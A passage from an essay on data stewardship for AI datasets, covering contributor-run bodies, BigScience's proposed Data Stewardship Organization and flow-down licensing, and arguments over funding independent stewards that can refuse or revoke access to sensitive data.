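**Bodies run by or for contributors** give the people who supplied the data some of the steward's powers. Jernite and colleagues describe Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, as an example. Its volunteer editors write and debate the policies and correct the content, while a foundation provides support. But its open licences let anyone reuse the text, so the editors have almost no power to refuse a particular use. This is a problem for some Indigenous communities, who worry that others will exploit knowledge they share there.

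Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of the speech recordings that its community contributed and licenses them on the condition that the benefits return to Māori, which fits the CARE principles. Outside researchers get less data as a result, but the power to refuse access is the reason for having a steward, because without it the community would have no more control over its data than before.

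### The Data Stewardship Organization

The most ambitious plan came from BigScience, the language-model project for which Jernite and colleagues designed the data governance. They wanted to use text from many countries without placing all of it under one owner, and proposed a network with six kinds of actor:

- **Rights-holders** wrote the text, own it or appear in it.
- **Providers**, such as a newspaper or an archive, bring it into the network.
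- **Hosts** store it and decide what to accept.
- **Modelers** apply to use it for research or training.
- **Helpers**, including lawyers and advocacy groups, advise on local law and on the effects on people.
- The **Data Stewardship Organization** brings representatives of all the others together.

Suppose the forum had joined. Its operator (the provider) signs an agreement with a university library (the host) that allows only non-profit health research. The library adds a condition that nobody may try to identify members. When a research team applies, it signs a second agreement containing both conditions and a promise not to pass the posts on. Jernite and colleagues call this "flow-down", because each party must hand on the restrictions it received. After a fixed period, the team may have to replace its copy with a new version, which leaves out any posts that members have asked the library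 to delete in the meantime.

The scheme would prevent licence laundering and deny the insurer access to the data. The Data Stewardship Organization does not sign these agreements. It supplies a standard contract for providers who cannot afford a lawyer, classifies other people's contracts so that a host can combine data from several providers, and helps hosts agree on what counts as a valid removal request. Hosts would operate in many countries, so that people could deal with one that knows their language and law.

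Eight values guide the design: inclusion, control over one's data, privacy, fair rewards, attribution, local knowledge, participation and doing no harm. The group drew them from the project's working documents and human rights treaties. It worried that the values of a thousand volunteers would not represent the world's speakers, so local knowledge takes precedence in local decisions and participants can revise the list. The values can conflict. For example, a provider who insists on payment may exclude the poorly funded researchers whom inclusion should help. The paper offers a forum for settling such disputes rather than a rule.

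BigScience's results fell short of the plan. The project trained its model, BLOOM, on a corpus of 498 components but could distribute only 223 of them, or 45%. That figure counts components regardless of size, so it does not give the share of the text. The plan never required free distribution, and the other 275 components could have stayed with hosts who let approved modelers use them. Without such hosts, outsiders cannot inspect those components.

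There is much less evidence about the Data Stewardship Organization than about the corpus. Jernite and colleagues published its structure and a template agreement, but they reported no case in which it settled a removal request or ended a modeler's access. They also named no permanent source of money. BigScience was a workshop planned to last a year, while a steward must still be able to respond when a forum member writes ten years later. The proposal usefully shows that people from 60 countries could agree on a design, but it does not show whether anyone can run the organization.

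### Should stewards be independent?

The case for an independent steward, separate from both a dataset's creators and its main users, is that many harms appear only years after release, as LFW's did. By then the creators may have left, and those who remain benefit from continued use. No single user has a reason to warn the others. A lasting body with no stake in the dataset's popularity could watch for harms and warn users.

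Narayanan, who worked on the study of face datasets, suggested the National AI Research Resource as a steward in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. The resource was then a proposal for giving American academics cheaper computing and data. He argued that it could start by letting dataset creators contact their users, and go on to review research proposals, examine planned derivatives and take reports of abuse. He wrote that such reports at present amount to "vigilante justice", in which a dataset changes only if the outcry is loud enough. Barnett's experience with Kaggle five years after the face study fits that description.

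Cost is the obvious objection. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* calls the idea noble but expects great difficulty in funding such organisations. Sharing a steward among many datasets would help. For illustration, a steward paid $100,000 a year to look after 200 datasets would cost $500 a year for each. A dataset with many applicants or removal requests would need far more, but most need very little, and a permanent page with a contact who can be replaced costs almost nothing.

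The same report raises the problem of incentives. Universities reward new results, so few researchers will choose to spend a career answering removal requests, and few dataset creators will volunteer for extra supervision. Conferences and funders could require a steward as a condition of publication or a grant. Authors would probably resist this more than they resisted the 2025 NeurIPS rule on hosting, because a steward who can refuse users makes a dataset less popular.

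**Slower access** troubles me less than who might lose access altogether — a student without a university address, say, or a critic.

Prabhu and Birhane could audit Tiny Images because anyone could download it, and they credited ImageNet with allowing examination when more secretive collections do not. A steward who fears embarrassment could deny such critics access and cite privacy as the reason. The FaceFeels plan partly addresses this by reserving a copy for auditors and setting a deadline for deciding appeals. Someone other than the steward should hear those appeals.

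The hardest objection is that no steward can recall copies from strangers' computers. After an open release, an independent steward has no more control over them than the creators did. Regulators can sometimes reach a copy when they know who holds it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained facial-recognition models on them. After a US Federal Trade Commission case, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models, according to BTW Media's *Clarifai deletes OkCupid data after FTC probe* (2026). This came 12 years after the transfer, in a case with a single known recipient. A publication check can make a copy less useful to academics, but it doesn't affect a company that never publishes.

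The objection therefore defeats the case for appointing a steward after an open release, but it is much weaker if the steward is appointed before. A steward who holds the only copy can keep the data on its own computers and let researchers run their programs there, as UK Biobank now does for most of its users. This makes some research slower and more expensive, and a determined user may still find a way to take records out.

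Independent stewardship is worth its drawbacks for datasets that describe identifiable people and cover matters such as health, children or faces. The forum team should have placed its posts with a university archive before publishing the paper, with two or three forum members on the panel that reviews applications. A collection of 3D furniture models needs only a DOI, a version history and a monitored contact address.
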